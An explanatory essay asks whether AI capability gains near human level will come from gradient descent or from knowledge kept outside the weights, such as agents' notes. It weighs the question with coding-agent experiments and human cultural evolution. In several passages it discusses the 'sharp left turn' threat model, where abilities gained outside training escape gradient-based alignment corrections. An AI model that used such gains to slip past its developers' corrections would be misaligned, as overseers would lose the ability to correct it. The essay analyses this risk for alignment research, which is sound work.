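# Will AI capability gains near human level come mainly from gradient descent or from knowledge accumulated outside training?

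## What does it mean for capability to come from outside training?

Developers build today's AI systems mainly by training, in which an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network performs well. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares suggested that once an AI system becomes general enough, its newest gains "might not have come from gradient descent", much as human technology accumulated in culture rather than in genes.

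Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. The suggestion matters for alignment because many of the methods developers use to correct a system's behaviour are forms of gradient descent. If the system gains new abilities some other way, those corrections may not apply to them. There is now evidence about the suggestion, but "come from" can mean several things, and how to interpret the evidence depends on which meaning is used.

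### How training puts ability into weights

A neural network consists of simple processing units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Large models have billions of weights, which are random before training.

To train the network, developers first define a loss, a single number that measures how wrong its outputs are. For each weight w, the computer works out the slope of the loss L, that is, how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. It then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

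w(new) = w(old) − η × (slope of L at w)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss is (w − 3)². At w = 1 the loss is 4 and the slope is −4, so a step with η = 0.1 moves the weight to 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. Further steps bring w closer to 3. A teaching page from San Diego State University (SDSU) compares the procedure to hiking down a mountain in thick fog, where the walker can feel only the slope underfoot. A gradient step can therefore improve only what the loss measures, on the examples developers supply.

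The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages in training a general-purpose model. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and other material, and for a language model the loss measures how badly it predicts what comes next. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and gives the model a broad knowledge of languages, facts, programming and styles of argument. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model makes attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and gradient steps make the better attempts more likely. One common version raises the probability of attempts that score above the average for a group of attempts at the same task, and lowers the probability of those that score below it. The scores may reflect human preferences or an automatic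 check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Because the grader only needs to recognise success, reinforcement learning can strengthen ways of working that no document in the pretraining data demonstrates.

According to the same *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training (the stage that includes reinforcement learning) and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. Reinforcement learning changes the weights by gradient descent, just as pretraining does, so the shift toward post-training is not a move away from training, though the finding is sometimes read that way.

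### What a model can do while its weights stay fixed

Once a developer releases a model, its weights usually stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change them. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier. Another reason is commercial. IBM's Gabe Goodhart argues in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that fixed weights let customers trust that what worked yesterday will work today.

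A model with fixed weights can still behave differently, because its output also depends on its input. If a prompt contains a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task, the model will often do the next case correctly. This is called in-context learning. Buckman stresses in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that a handful of examples may be enough, whereas fine-tuning the weights for a new skill takes a large dataset and a lot of computation. But the improvement lasts only as long as the examples remain in the input.

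Software around the model, called a scaffold, can remove that limitation. It gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a terminal for running code, along with a place to keep files and a way of working through long tasks. A model in a scaffold can test a guess, write down the result and read it again next week. A developer can run many copies of the same weights at once, and any copy that can open the file can read what another copy wrote.

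Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session begins with nothing from earlier conversations in the model's input. The scaffold then loads the user's written instructions and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's own notes, such as build commands, debugging insights, and the user's preferences. This note-taking is on by default, with a separate set of notes for each codebase. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found five agents that carried nothing from one session to the next and five that carried something over, all of the latter intended for interactive work with a programmer.

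Some writers use "continual learning" only for updates to the weights after release. Patel uses it that way in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), and sets out the case that such updates may prove unnecessary because a long enough context window might hold the six months of experience a new employee needs to become useful. A broader sense is more helpful here, covering any lasting improvement from experience after deployment, wherever the system stores it.

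### Knowledge that lasts, computation that is gone, and methods that need new weights

People who say that AI now improves "outside training" may have any of three things in mind.

External knowledge is knowledge that a system has worked out and can reuse, but that is stored outside its weights, in notes, code, prompts or libraries of proved lemmas. It can build up over time and is the nearest counterpart to human culture, so Soares's comparison depends on it.

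Run-time computation is the thinking a model does while someone uses it. Recent models solve harder problems by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. If nobody keeps those steps, the model has to redo the work in the next session. Thinking for an hour instead of a minute then makes the model more capable on each question, but it doesn't improve from one question to the next.

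Better training methods are knowledge too, and AI systems increasingly help to find them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. As The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Faster growth in training compute did not cause it. This does not show that Soares's forecast has come true, because the benchmark scores belong to newly trained models. An improved training method does not improve the model that helped to devise it. It takes effect only when gradient descent produces new weights, and developers can then apply their alignment training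 too. When the question is whether gradients still reach the new ability, such progress counts as training, even if AI systems supplied most of the ideas.

### Two tests for "driven by"

Let A(W, E, C) stand for how well a system performs with weights W, external store E and an amount C of run-time computation. The freeze test keeps the weights and the computation as they were at the start, lets the store grow from E₀ to E₁, and measures the gain:

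A(W₀, E₁, C) − A(W₀, E₀, C)

One can then set this beside the gain when the weights are free to change as well. The wipe test begins at the other end. It takes the finished system, deletes what the system has stored, and measures the share of ability left:

A(W₁, E₀, C) / A(W₁, E₁, C)

Soares makes claims about both the growth of ability, which the freeze test addresses, and the whole stock of it, which the wipe test addresses. His forecast is about where an AI's further gains will come from, so the freeze test applies. He also remarks that much of what modern humans can do is in their textbooks and not their genomes. That claim is about the stock, and the wipe test for it would be to burn the textbooks.

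A coding agent that keeps notes is a simple example of how capability can come from both training and knowledge accumulated outside it. *CoReMem* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) ran agents through chains of programming tasks, where each task starts from the code that the previous one left. At the end of each task, the model writes a short memo without knowing what the next task will be. To decide what the memo should contain, the researchers removed parts of the earlier session's record one at a time and counted how many extra steps the next task then took. Information about where to look and what to run saved steps, but the agent's recorded reasoning did not. They then measured the share of tasks that three models solved without notes, with notes and unchanged weights, and with notes after reinforcement learning had trained the models to use them.

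| Model | No notes | Notes, weights frozen | Notes, weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 9 billion weights | 14.0% | 15.5% | 17.7% |
| Qwen, 27 billion weights | 21.0% | 23.4% | 25.7% |
| Gemma, 31 billion weights | 11.5% | 12.5% | 14.2% |

For the 27-billion-weight model, the total gain is 4.7 percentage points, and about half of it (2.4 points) appeared with the weights frozen. Extra computation does not explain that half, since the agent used almost the same number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) with notes as without. The notes look much less important under the wipe test. Li and colleagues put their benefit to the trained model at 2.3 points, so deleting them would leave about nine tenths of its ability. Because the notes supplied about half of the improvement but only about a tenth of the performance, one could defend either answer to whether the agent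 was "driven by" its notes, unless the question specifies which of the two it means.

These differences are small, they come from 50 chains of tasks, and the result depends on the kind of notebook. ReasoningBank, an earlier design that stores general strategies, took the frozen 27-billion-weight model to 25.2%, nearly level with the trained system, but it used more than twice as many tokens, so some of that gain may come from run-time computation. The models wrote the memos, but human researchers worked out what a memo should contain. A strict freeze test would hold the scaffold fixed too, so that it doesn't count human engineering as something the AI learned.

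Notes can matter far more than this when they bear directly on the job. In *Stratum*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) had one Claude model investigate eight real bugs in two Python projects and record what it found. A smaller Claude model then worked on the same bugs from scratch. It named the faulty file in 21 of 24 trials with the notes and in 6 of 24 without them, when it could still search the code. By the wipe test, less than a third of the ability survived. The experiment is small, and the notes were about the same bugs the second model had to diagnose, so they came close to giving it the answers. Li and colleagues tested whether notes from one task help with a different one, which is harder.

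Sehgal and colleagues also tried giving the smaller model the whole codebase in its input, with no notes, and it succeeded in 14 of 16 trials. The model could therefore recover much of what the wipe removed by reading everything, but this used nearly four times as many tokens as a complete session with notes, and every further call would use that many again. A notebook like this stores the results of earlier computation so that later sessions don't have to repeat it. It is harder to say whether a notebook can also take a model to results that it could not reach with any practical amount of fresh thinking, and the comparison with human culture depends on the answer.

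An agent's notebook can grow without the agent becoming more capable. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes retaining an update from showing that it improves later decisions, and recommends testing for improvement on matched tasks that the agent has not seen. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) adds that uncurated records can make an agent worse through noise and false matches. A freeze test must therefore measure performance on new tasks, and it should run long enough to show whether the gains continue or level off. Li and colleagues leave longer histories to future work.

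### What "near human level" meant in 2022

Soares's forecast applies only once an AI has intelligence "that is general enough to be dangerous", of a sort that humans have and chimpanzees do not. He did not define this threshold by a test score. *A central AI alignment problem*, the post in which he described it, introduced the term "sharp left turn" for a predicted point at which an AI's capabilities begin to generalise far while its alignment fails to follow. Such a system could master physics, bioengineering or psychology without specific training for its most skilled feats, just as humanity reached the moon without generations of natural selection among rocket engineers. Soares said explicitly that he did not mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself. Humans outstrip other animals without being able to do that.

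In 2022 nobody could test this on machines, and Soares argued from what he called the one real example available, the evolution of humans. By December 2026 there is more evidence. A common measure is the 50% time horizon, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model has a 50% success rate. METR (2026) found that this length had doubled about every 131 days on data from 2023 onwards, and by January its test suite already had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do. Agents that write and reread their own notes are in everyday use, and researchers can freeze or wipe those notes.

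The check can only be partial. Even if gradient descent accounts for most recent gains, a defender of the forecast can reply that the threshold still lies ahead, and Soares warned that he expected little further evidence before the sharp left turn. He did say he might change his mind if AI systems passed certain capability thresholds without such a turn, but he could not specify the thresholds in advance and only hoped to recognise them when they came. The mechanism is easier to test than the date. If knowledge outside the weights will become the main source of new ability, then systems that already work across many fields and keep their own notes should show some sign of it by improving as their notes accumulate, while their weights stay frozen.

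## Did human progress come from culture rather than genes?

Soares's comparison depends on the claim that human abilities grew enormously after natural selection stopped being their main source. This can be tested, because anthropologists have dated the growth of technology and geneticists can now measure recent selection in ancient DNA. The evidence supports most of the claim, but not the simple version in which genetic evolution stopped and culture took over.

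### How culture accumulates

Many animals have culture in the broad sense of behaviour that group members learn from one another. In cumulative culture, a narrower category, each generation keeps what it received and adds to it, until people inherit techniques that none of them could have invented alone. Researchers call this the ratchet effect. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, note that people can build on existing techniques by chaining them together, recombining them, or putting them to new uses.

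Accumulated knowledge is lost unless learners copy it well, and that can take years. In *Beyond social learning*, Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021) cite the New Guinean village of Langda, where apprentices begin making stone adzes at 12 or 13 and may need a decade to reach the highest level of skill. Watching an expert may not be enough. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example of hafting, which means fixing a stone point to a wooden handle with adhesive. People find this extremely hard to learn by observation alone, so early hafters probably had some form of teaching.

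Faithful copying by itself only preserves what a group already knows. Techniques improve because people choose whom to copy, and because they alter what they have copied. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, relates these two processes to the Price equation, a general description of evolutionary change. If z is the quality of a person's technique and w is the number of learners who copy it, the average quality changes from one generation to the next by

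Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

where a bar marks an average. The covariance term is positive when better techniques attract more learners. The other term measures how far learners change a technique as they take it over. Biologists often treat that term as negligible for genes, because mutations have no aim, but a person who modifies a spear usually has some idea of what would make it fly better. (Mesoudi warns that the two processes separate this cleanly only when selection is weak.)

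He also simulated them in a model where everyone has a technique scored from 0 to 100 and the average starts at 10. Each newcomer copies the best technique of the previous generation with probability s, and otherwise copies someone at random. The newcomer then changes the technique by a random amount, which can be biased upward to represent deliberate improvement. The population reaches the top of the scale with selective copying alone, and also with deliberate improvement alone. We therefore can't tell from the spread of an invention which of the two was responsible.

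Selective copying works faster in a large population, because the best of a thousand attempts usually beats the best of ten. If people copy at random and rely on their own improvements, the average improves at the same pace whatever the population size. Mesoudi cites laboratory experiments in which larger groups kept more complex tools going because learners had more demonstrators. Whether this explains the toolkits of past societies is much less certain, and archaeologists still argue about it. Better tools could be the cause of larger populations, since they feed more people, and even a small band may need elaborate equipment in a harsh climate. Population size is also a poor guide to how many people a learner meets. Singh and colleagues point out that octopuses can learn from one another but probably have no culture if, as some researchers suspect, they seldom meet.

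### What human learners have that other animals lack

If human progress came from culture, human children should be unusually good at acquiring culture, even before they have acquired much of it. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward after it moved, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

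The children and the chimpanzees both succeeded in about 68% of trials on the physical tasks, and the orangutans in about 59%. The children succeeded in about 74% of trials on the social tasks, compared with 33 to 36% for the two ape species. If the children were simply more intelligent in general, they should have done better than both species on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised skills for learning from others, which appear early and let them acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge.

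A human experimenter ran every session, which may have helped the children most on the social tasks. The children were also only two years old, with years of growth ahead, whereas the chimpanzees were ten on average, so adult humans might outdo apes on physical problems even with little culture to draw on. The result shows where the human advantage begins but does not rule out other inborn advantages.

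Invention matters as well as learning. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which one trained bumblebee's trick of pulling a string to get food spread to most of a colony's foragers, although almost no bee could discover it alone. Bees can evidently pass on a technique but may rarely invent one worth passing on. Researchers disagree about how much weight invention deserves. A 2020 paper proposed shifting the explanation of cumulative culture from transmission to technological innovation. In *A theory limited in scope and evidence*, Miu, Boyd and colleagues (2020) replied that the proposal lacked data and explanatory power, and that a full theory has to combine both.

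Some researchers doubt that accumulation is what sets humans apart. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compared human culture with animal cultures and with two other ways of passing on traits without changing the DNA sequence, epigenetic inheritance (in which parents transmit chemical marks that affect how genes work) and parental effects. They concluded that other species also show cumulative change and accurate transmission. For instance, humpback whale songs grow more complex over time, and chimpanzees have used tools for thousands and perhaps millions of years, according to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024). Morgan and Feldman argue that human culture differs because it keeps going, while these other systems run into constraints and stop.

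Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Under the stricter definition, which Colagè and d'Errico use, a culture is cumulative only if it contains things no individual could invent. They think this definition does not readily apply to other animals. The term "open-ended" also describes what happened more than it explains it. Colagè and d'Errico's distinction between getting better at exploiting one natural phenomenon and bringing new phenomena into use may help here. A whale song can become more intricate but leads only to more song, whereas fire led people to cooking, and later to pottery and metal.

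### Three million years of stone tools

Stone survives, so stone tools give the longest record of what hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) could make. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) broke down how each kind of tool was made into steps. Their sample contained 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, as ScienceAlert reported in *A critical boom in technology*. To estimate what is possible without cumulative culture, Paige and Perreault also counted the steps in tools made by apes, in flakes knocked off at random, and in attempts by modern people who had never worked stone. These took between one and six steps.

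| Period | Steps in hominin toolmaking |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Tools became clearly more complex than the baseline only after about 600,000 years ago. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* adds that Neanderthal tools took nine to 13 steps to make, so our own species was not the only one to exceed the baseline.

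For some 2.7 million years hominins made stone tools that barely became more complex. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the skill. Either they handed it down without adding much, or it was simple enough for each generation to rediscover. Either way, having tools did not set off rapid progress. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the appearance of more modern-looking features in African fossils to after 900,000 years ago, before tool complexity took off. This order of events fits the idea that knowledge could not accumulate until hominins became better learners, but it cannot prove it.

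The date of 600,000 years also depends on the material studied. Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets or wooden structures may have become complex earlier and left no trace. Key lists barbed bone points from about 800,000 years ago.

### How fast does culture change?

Many writers assume that culture changes faster than bodies do. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, measured it, using 573 rates of change in artefacts (the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots, the depth of pit houses) and 503 rates of change in animal bodies. He expressed both in darwins, a unit defined as

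d = |ln(x₂/x₁)| / Δt

where x₁ and x₂ are the average size at the start and the end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years.

Measured rates of change look faster over short intervals, because over long ones reversals cancel out and traits settle down. Archaeologists can usually date recent objects more precisely than ancient ones, so part of the apparent speeding-up of human history comes from how they measure it. Perreault corrected for this by comparing changes in technologies and animal bodies over equal intervals. Over a month, the two changed by about the same amount. Over a year, technologies changed by roughly 2.2% and animal bodies by 1.5%. Over a thousand years, the figures were about 42% and 6%.

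Modern culture looks slower by a similar method. In 2020 Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues published an analysis of 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels and 170,577 articles from the British Medical Journal. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* reported that features such as loud guitars, engine power and medical topics changed about as fast as Darwin's finches and other animals that biologists had chosen because they evolve visibly. Perreault objected, in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), that those animals have generations of about a year. Human generations take 20 years or more, so culture that changes as fast as those animals changes much faster than human biology. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of his cultural objects changes faster than human genes. He had no data on computers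 but expected that they would have shown very fast change.

The measured pace of change also depends on what is counted. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, found that the number of albums reaching the charts' top ranks each year rose from roughly a dozen to about 40 over three decades. Lambert and colleagues measured the content of the songs, which can stay much the same while individual hits come and go faster.

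None of these studies measures ability. A pot with thinner walls or a novel with less grief in it may be no better than earlier ones. But the studies do show that culture can change far faster than human genes can, which must be true for Soares's claim to hold. The size of the gain depends on what people could do with their knowledge, and the crudest indicator of that is how many people it could feed. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* puts the world's population at perhaps six million just before farming and almost seven billion in recent times, a rise of more than a thousandfold in about 11,000 years.

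### Genes kept changing

Geneticists long had reason to think that natural selection had done little to humans lately, since they found few cases in which a helpful variant had swept through a whole population. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, have overturned that view for at least one region. They assembled genomes from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. For each of 9.7 million genetic variants they fitted a model of the form

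ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + s·t + g

Here p is the variant's frequency in the population where a person lived, t is the date, α is a constant, and g accounts for how closely the people in the sample were related, which removes the effect of migrations. If the model fits significantly better with a nonzero s, the variant was steadily becoming more or less common in a way that ancestry cannot explain, and selection is the likely cause.

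They identified 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection exceeded 99%, and estimated that the true number is above 3,800. The largest previous study of this kind had found 21. A variant that greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease spread from almost nobody to about 20% of people in 4,000 years, presumably because it protected against some infection. Variants for light skin also spread, as did combinations of variants that are associated with less body fat today. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) examined 7,244 people across five world regions and found 31 signals of selection, so selection was not confined to West Eurasia.

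Such changes might have made people cleverer, and so explain some of the progress that Soares credits to culture. Akbari and colleagues found that a genetic score that predicts intelligence test results today rose by 0.74 standard deviations per ten thousand years. But they caution that the tests mean nothing for preliterate societies, that the variants in the score overlap heavily with those that affect diabetes risk, and that variants linked to brain volume showed no trend.

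Even taken at face value, the shift is too small and came too early to account for modern abilities. People who differ by 0.74 standard deviations on the score live side by side today and use the same technology. The score also captures only part of what makes people differ on the tests, so the change in test results would be smaller. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago, before printing, steam power or modern medicine.

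Culture caused much of the recent selection, a process biologists call gene–culture coevolution. Adults in several herding populations evolved the ability to digest milk after their ancestors began to keep animals. In West Africa, farmers cleared forest, mosquitoes multiplied, and a gene variant that protects against malaria spread. Key traces the same process much further back. Modern people with longer fingers and a stronger grip use stone flakes more efficiently, so toolmaking would have favoured the genes for such hands, and better hands would have made more demanding tools worthwhile. Cutting up food made it easier to chew, and teeth and jaws became smaller.

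The balance between genes and culture may have shifted since. Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that culture has more potential than genes to adapt people to their surroundings. They also think culture increasingly bypasses and weakens genetic evolution, as when spectacles are so widely available that poor eyesight is little disadvantage. They describe this shift as a transition that may still be under way. But Akbari and colleagues found from ancient DNA that selection on immune and metabolic traits grew stronger in the Bronze Age, when people lived in larger numbers, ate new foods and kept animals close. Culture can therefore strengthen natural selection as well as weaken it. That selection was largely for coping with new diets and diseases, though, and no one suggests that it led to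 inventions such as bronze.

### One threshold or several?

Soares describes a single threshold that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. One candidate is the rise in tool complexity 600,000 years ago. The record contains at least four later candidates, which may have been part of that rise, and genes had a different role in each.

Because language leaves no fossils, Colagè and d'Errico studied it indirectly. They asked what kind of teaching each of 103 Palaeolithic skills and practices would need to survive from one generation to the next. They inferred that people could explain things to one another, perhaps with gestures as well as speech, by at least 600,000 years ago, and that the tipping point for modern language came between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. If they are right, language developed over several hundred thousand years, while brains were also evolving. Of the candidates,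 language is the one that most plausibly depended in large part on genetic change.

Archaeologists use the term "behavioural modernity" for the appearance of art, ornaments and other signs of symbolic thought. Symbolic objects became much more common after about 45,000 years ago. Colagè and d'Errico cite one analysis that found the increase too sharp to be explained by the poor survival of older objects. They also cite a study of present-day African foragers, who have fully modern minds but would leave few symbolic remains, so the scarcity of symbolic objects before that date is weak evidence that earlier people lacked modern minds. Some writers have taken the increase as a sign of a genetic change in the brain. *Game-Changing Innovations* presents a mathematical model in which some inventions change the rate at which further inventions appear or survive, causing the cultural repertoire to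 grow suddenly without any biological change.

Farming began around 13,000 years ago. Cemeteries across the Northern Hemisphere show an abrupt increase in the proportion of skeletons from people aged 5 to 19, which archaeologists take as a sign of rapid population growth. It is fairly clear that people changed how they lived first, and that their genes for digestion and immunity changed in response.

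Modern science is the easiest progress to attribute to culture rather than genes. The past 400 years span about 14 generations. At the median strength of selection that Akbari and colleagues measured, 0.86% per generation, a genetic variant with a frequency of 50% would reach 53% at most in that time. Yet in less than a century the human population grew fourfold and economic output sixfold, according to *Evolution and sustainability*. This growth came from new instruments, methods and institutions, which spread within single lifetimes.

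The record of human progress looks like a series of accelerations, and genes mattered less in each successive one. This fits Soares's general picture better than it fits a sharp turn. Hundreds of thousands of years passed between the first signs of cumulative culture and the moon landing, and for most of that time an observer would have seen little change.

### How much of the gain belongs to culture

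The freeze test is a way to separate the contributions of genes and culture to human progress. Suppose the genes of people who lived 45,000 years ago had stayed exactly the same while knowledge grew to its present size. No one can run this experiment, but comparing populations that have lived far apart for tens of thousands of years comes close. Akbari and colleagues note that earlier studies found only a handful of genetic differences where everyone in one population has one variant and everyone in another has a different one. Children from all of these populations learn whatever languages and technologies they grow up with. An infant from 45,000 years ago would probably do the same, though it would probably have some trouble with milk and modern germs.

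The opposite experiment is to keep human culture but change the learner. Herrmann's apes had grown up in close contact with human carers and still solved only about half as many social problems as two-year-old children. More human knowledge would not have given them human abilities. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child raised outside any culture would also develop few distinctively human skills. Genes and culture therefore combine more like a product than a sum, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of human ability is due to each.

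It does make sense to ask how much of the growth since a given date came from culture. Culture accounts for practically all of it during the centuries of modern science. The case for culture is nearly as strong for the period since farming began, despite the selection that geneticists have found, and it is good for the last 45,000 years. It is weaker for the period between 600,000 and 100,000 years ago, because the capacity for language was probably still evolving while toolkits grew. Over the millions of years before that, genetic evolution produced the hands, brains and social skills that let our ancestors make use of culture. Later generations added far more knowledge than biological change.

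## Why might AI follow the human pattern?

The human record is a single case. It tells us something about AI only if the conditions that moved human progress from genes to culture also hold for AI. Soares never lists those conditions, but his argument needs four of them:

1. A slow process builds a learner that is general enough to master things the process never selected for. This process is the outer optimiser: evolution for humans, gradient descent for AI.
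2. The learner can improve through its own work.
3. It can keep its gains and build on them.
4. It gains more in this way than the outer optimiser adds over the same period.

If all four hold, most later gains come from the learner. Any of them could fail for AI, even though all four held for humans.

### A learner that goes beyond its training

Soares illustrates the first condition with the moon landing. Natural selection favored only survival and reproduction, but the brains it produced could also learn orbital mechanics.

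Soares argues that gradient descent can produce such general abilities because very different training tasks all reward the same habits of accurate thinking. He says a simple logical structure underlies those habits, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie what happens when four people pool their apples and divide them up. He compares competence to a well that a system can slide into from many starting points, which would explain how natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight.

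AI can follow the human pattern only if training produces a way of learning, not just a very large collection of skills. It is hard to tell the two apart from ordinary test scores. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) asks readers to imagine someone who has read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night. He thinks this person could recombine what they already knew, without learning anything new, to do programming tasks that take a professional eight hours.

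The learner doesn't have to be able to redesign itself, as Soares noted when he set recursive self-improvement aside. Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that people 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, and that humans got from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them bigger brains or new training data. AI systems that build better AI systems would correspond to early humans breeding cleverer descendants, which is not how humans progressed. Byrnes therefore treats this kind of learning as a route to greater ability distinct from both larger models and automated AI research.

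### Having ideas and judging them

Soares wrote his second 2022 post mostly as imagined conversations with other alignment researchers, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of their views. In one conversation, Vivek Hebbar suggests that each gradient step makes an AI a little more capable and also teaches it a little about what its developers value, so enough training should deliver both. Soares replies that this assumes all the system's gains come from training. He expects many to come from elsewhere, because an intelligence can "snowball", gaining one ability after another without also becoming aligned.

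He says little about what would keep the process going. Byrnes names three ingredients: generating new ideas, selecting the ones that work, and accumulating them without limit, so that each success builds on earlier ones. Evolution has all three, since mutations supply variety, natural selection keeps the useful ones, and later mutations add to them. So does science, where people propose ideas, discard the failures and put the rest in textbooks.

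His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new information, because they can tell a promising idea from a bad one. Quintin Pope, who rejects Soares's comparison between evolution and AI training, accepts that self-teaching depends on this ability. As Byrnes quotes him, a system that teaches itself must be better at recognising good work than at producing it, so that it can make many attempts and learn from the best.

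In some fields a computer can do the judging. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn chess by playing against itself because a simple program can detect checkmate. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an agent using Lean settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent that only alternated between writing proofs with a language model and checking them in Lean solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest ones.

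Lean can't check a business plan, a military strategy or a moral argument. Byrnes therefore distinguishes judging by experiment, which relies on new evidence from outside, from judging by discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what one already knows. Evolution uses only experiment, mathematicians with pen and paper use only discernment, and most research mixes the two. Byrnes thinks discernment is the bottleneck on the problems he cares most about, such as developing new technologies. He argues that some scientists make far more lasting progress per measurement than others because they are better at choosing what to measure and understanding what they find. People also get better at discernment with practice, even when nothing outside confirms their judgements.

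Byrnes raises the objection that fields with no outside check, such as moral philosophy and economics, make the least progress, and he grants it a kernel of truth. If the objection is largely right, AI will outgrow its training only where someone can test the results, though that would still cover a great deal. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods to carry over to anything "you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not reach far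 beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming.

There is some evidence from mathematics that AI systems have discernment as well as access to a checker. In September 2026 OpenAI had roughly 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the smooth flow of a fluid can break down. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced a proof in 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. This closely resembles Byrnes's locked building. The agents may have checked pieces in Lean, but they apparently settled on the whole proof before Lean had verified it, which takes some ability to judge one's own work.

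In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had given its agents. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 with machine-checkable code, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. Four days later, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Mathematicians will need much longer to find all the errors, but so few early failures would be a good sign of discernment if the agents themselves decided which of their attempts had succeeded.

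A likely source of such discernment is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which would store it in the weights. Human mathematicians, by contrast, sharpen their judgement while they work. If an AI's judgement improves only through retraining, the AI can improve through its own work for a while but will then need more gradient descent to go further.

### Keeping what it learns

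In January 2025 Byrnes wrote that no publicly available model had all three ingredients to any significant degree, though he allowed that unreleased models might already be different. He accepted that models could judge ideas, since a chatbot gives a decent answer when asked whether an idea is plausible. But he argued that these judgements didn't last. A person who realises that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and a healthy science removes its mistakes from the next edition of the textbook. A model could do something similar only within its context window (the limited amount of text it can take in at once) or when its developers trained it further. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture by itself.

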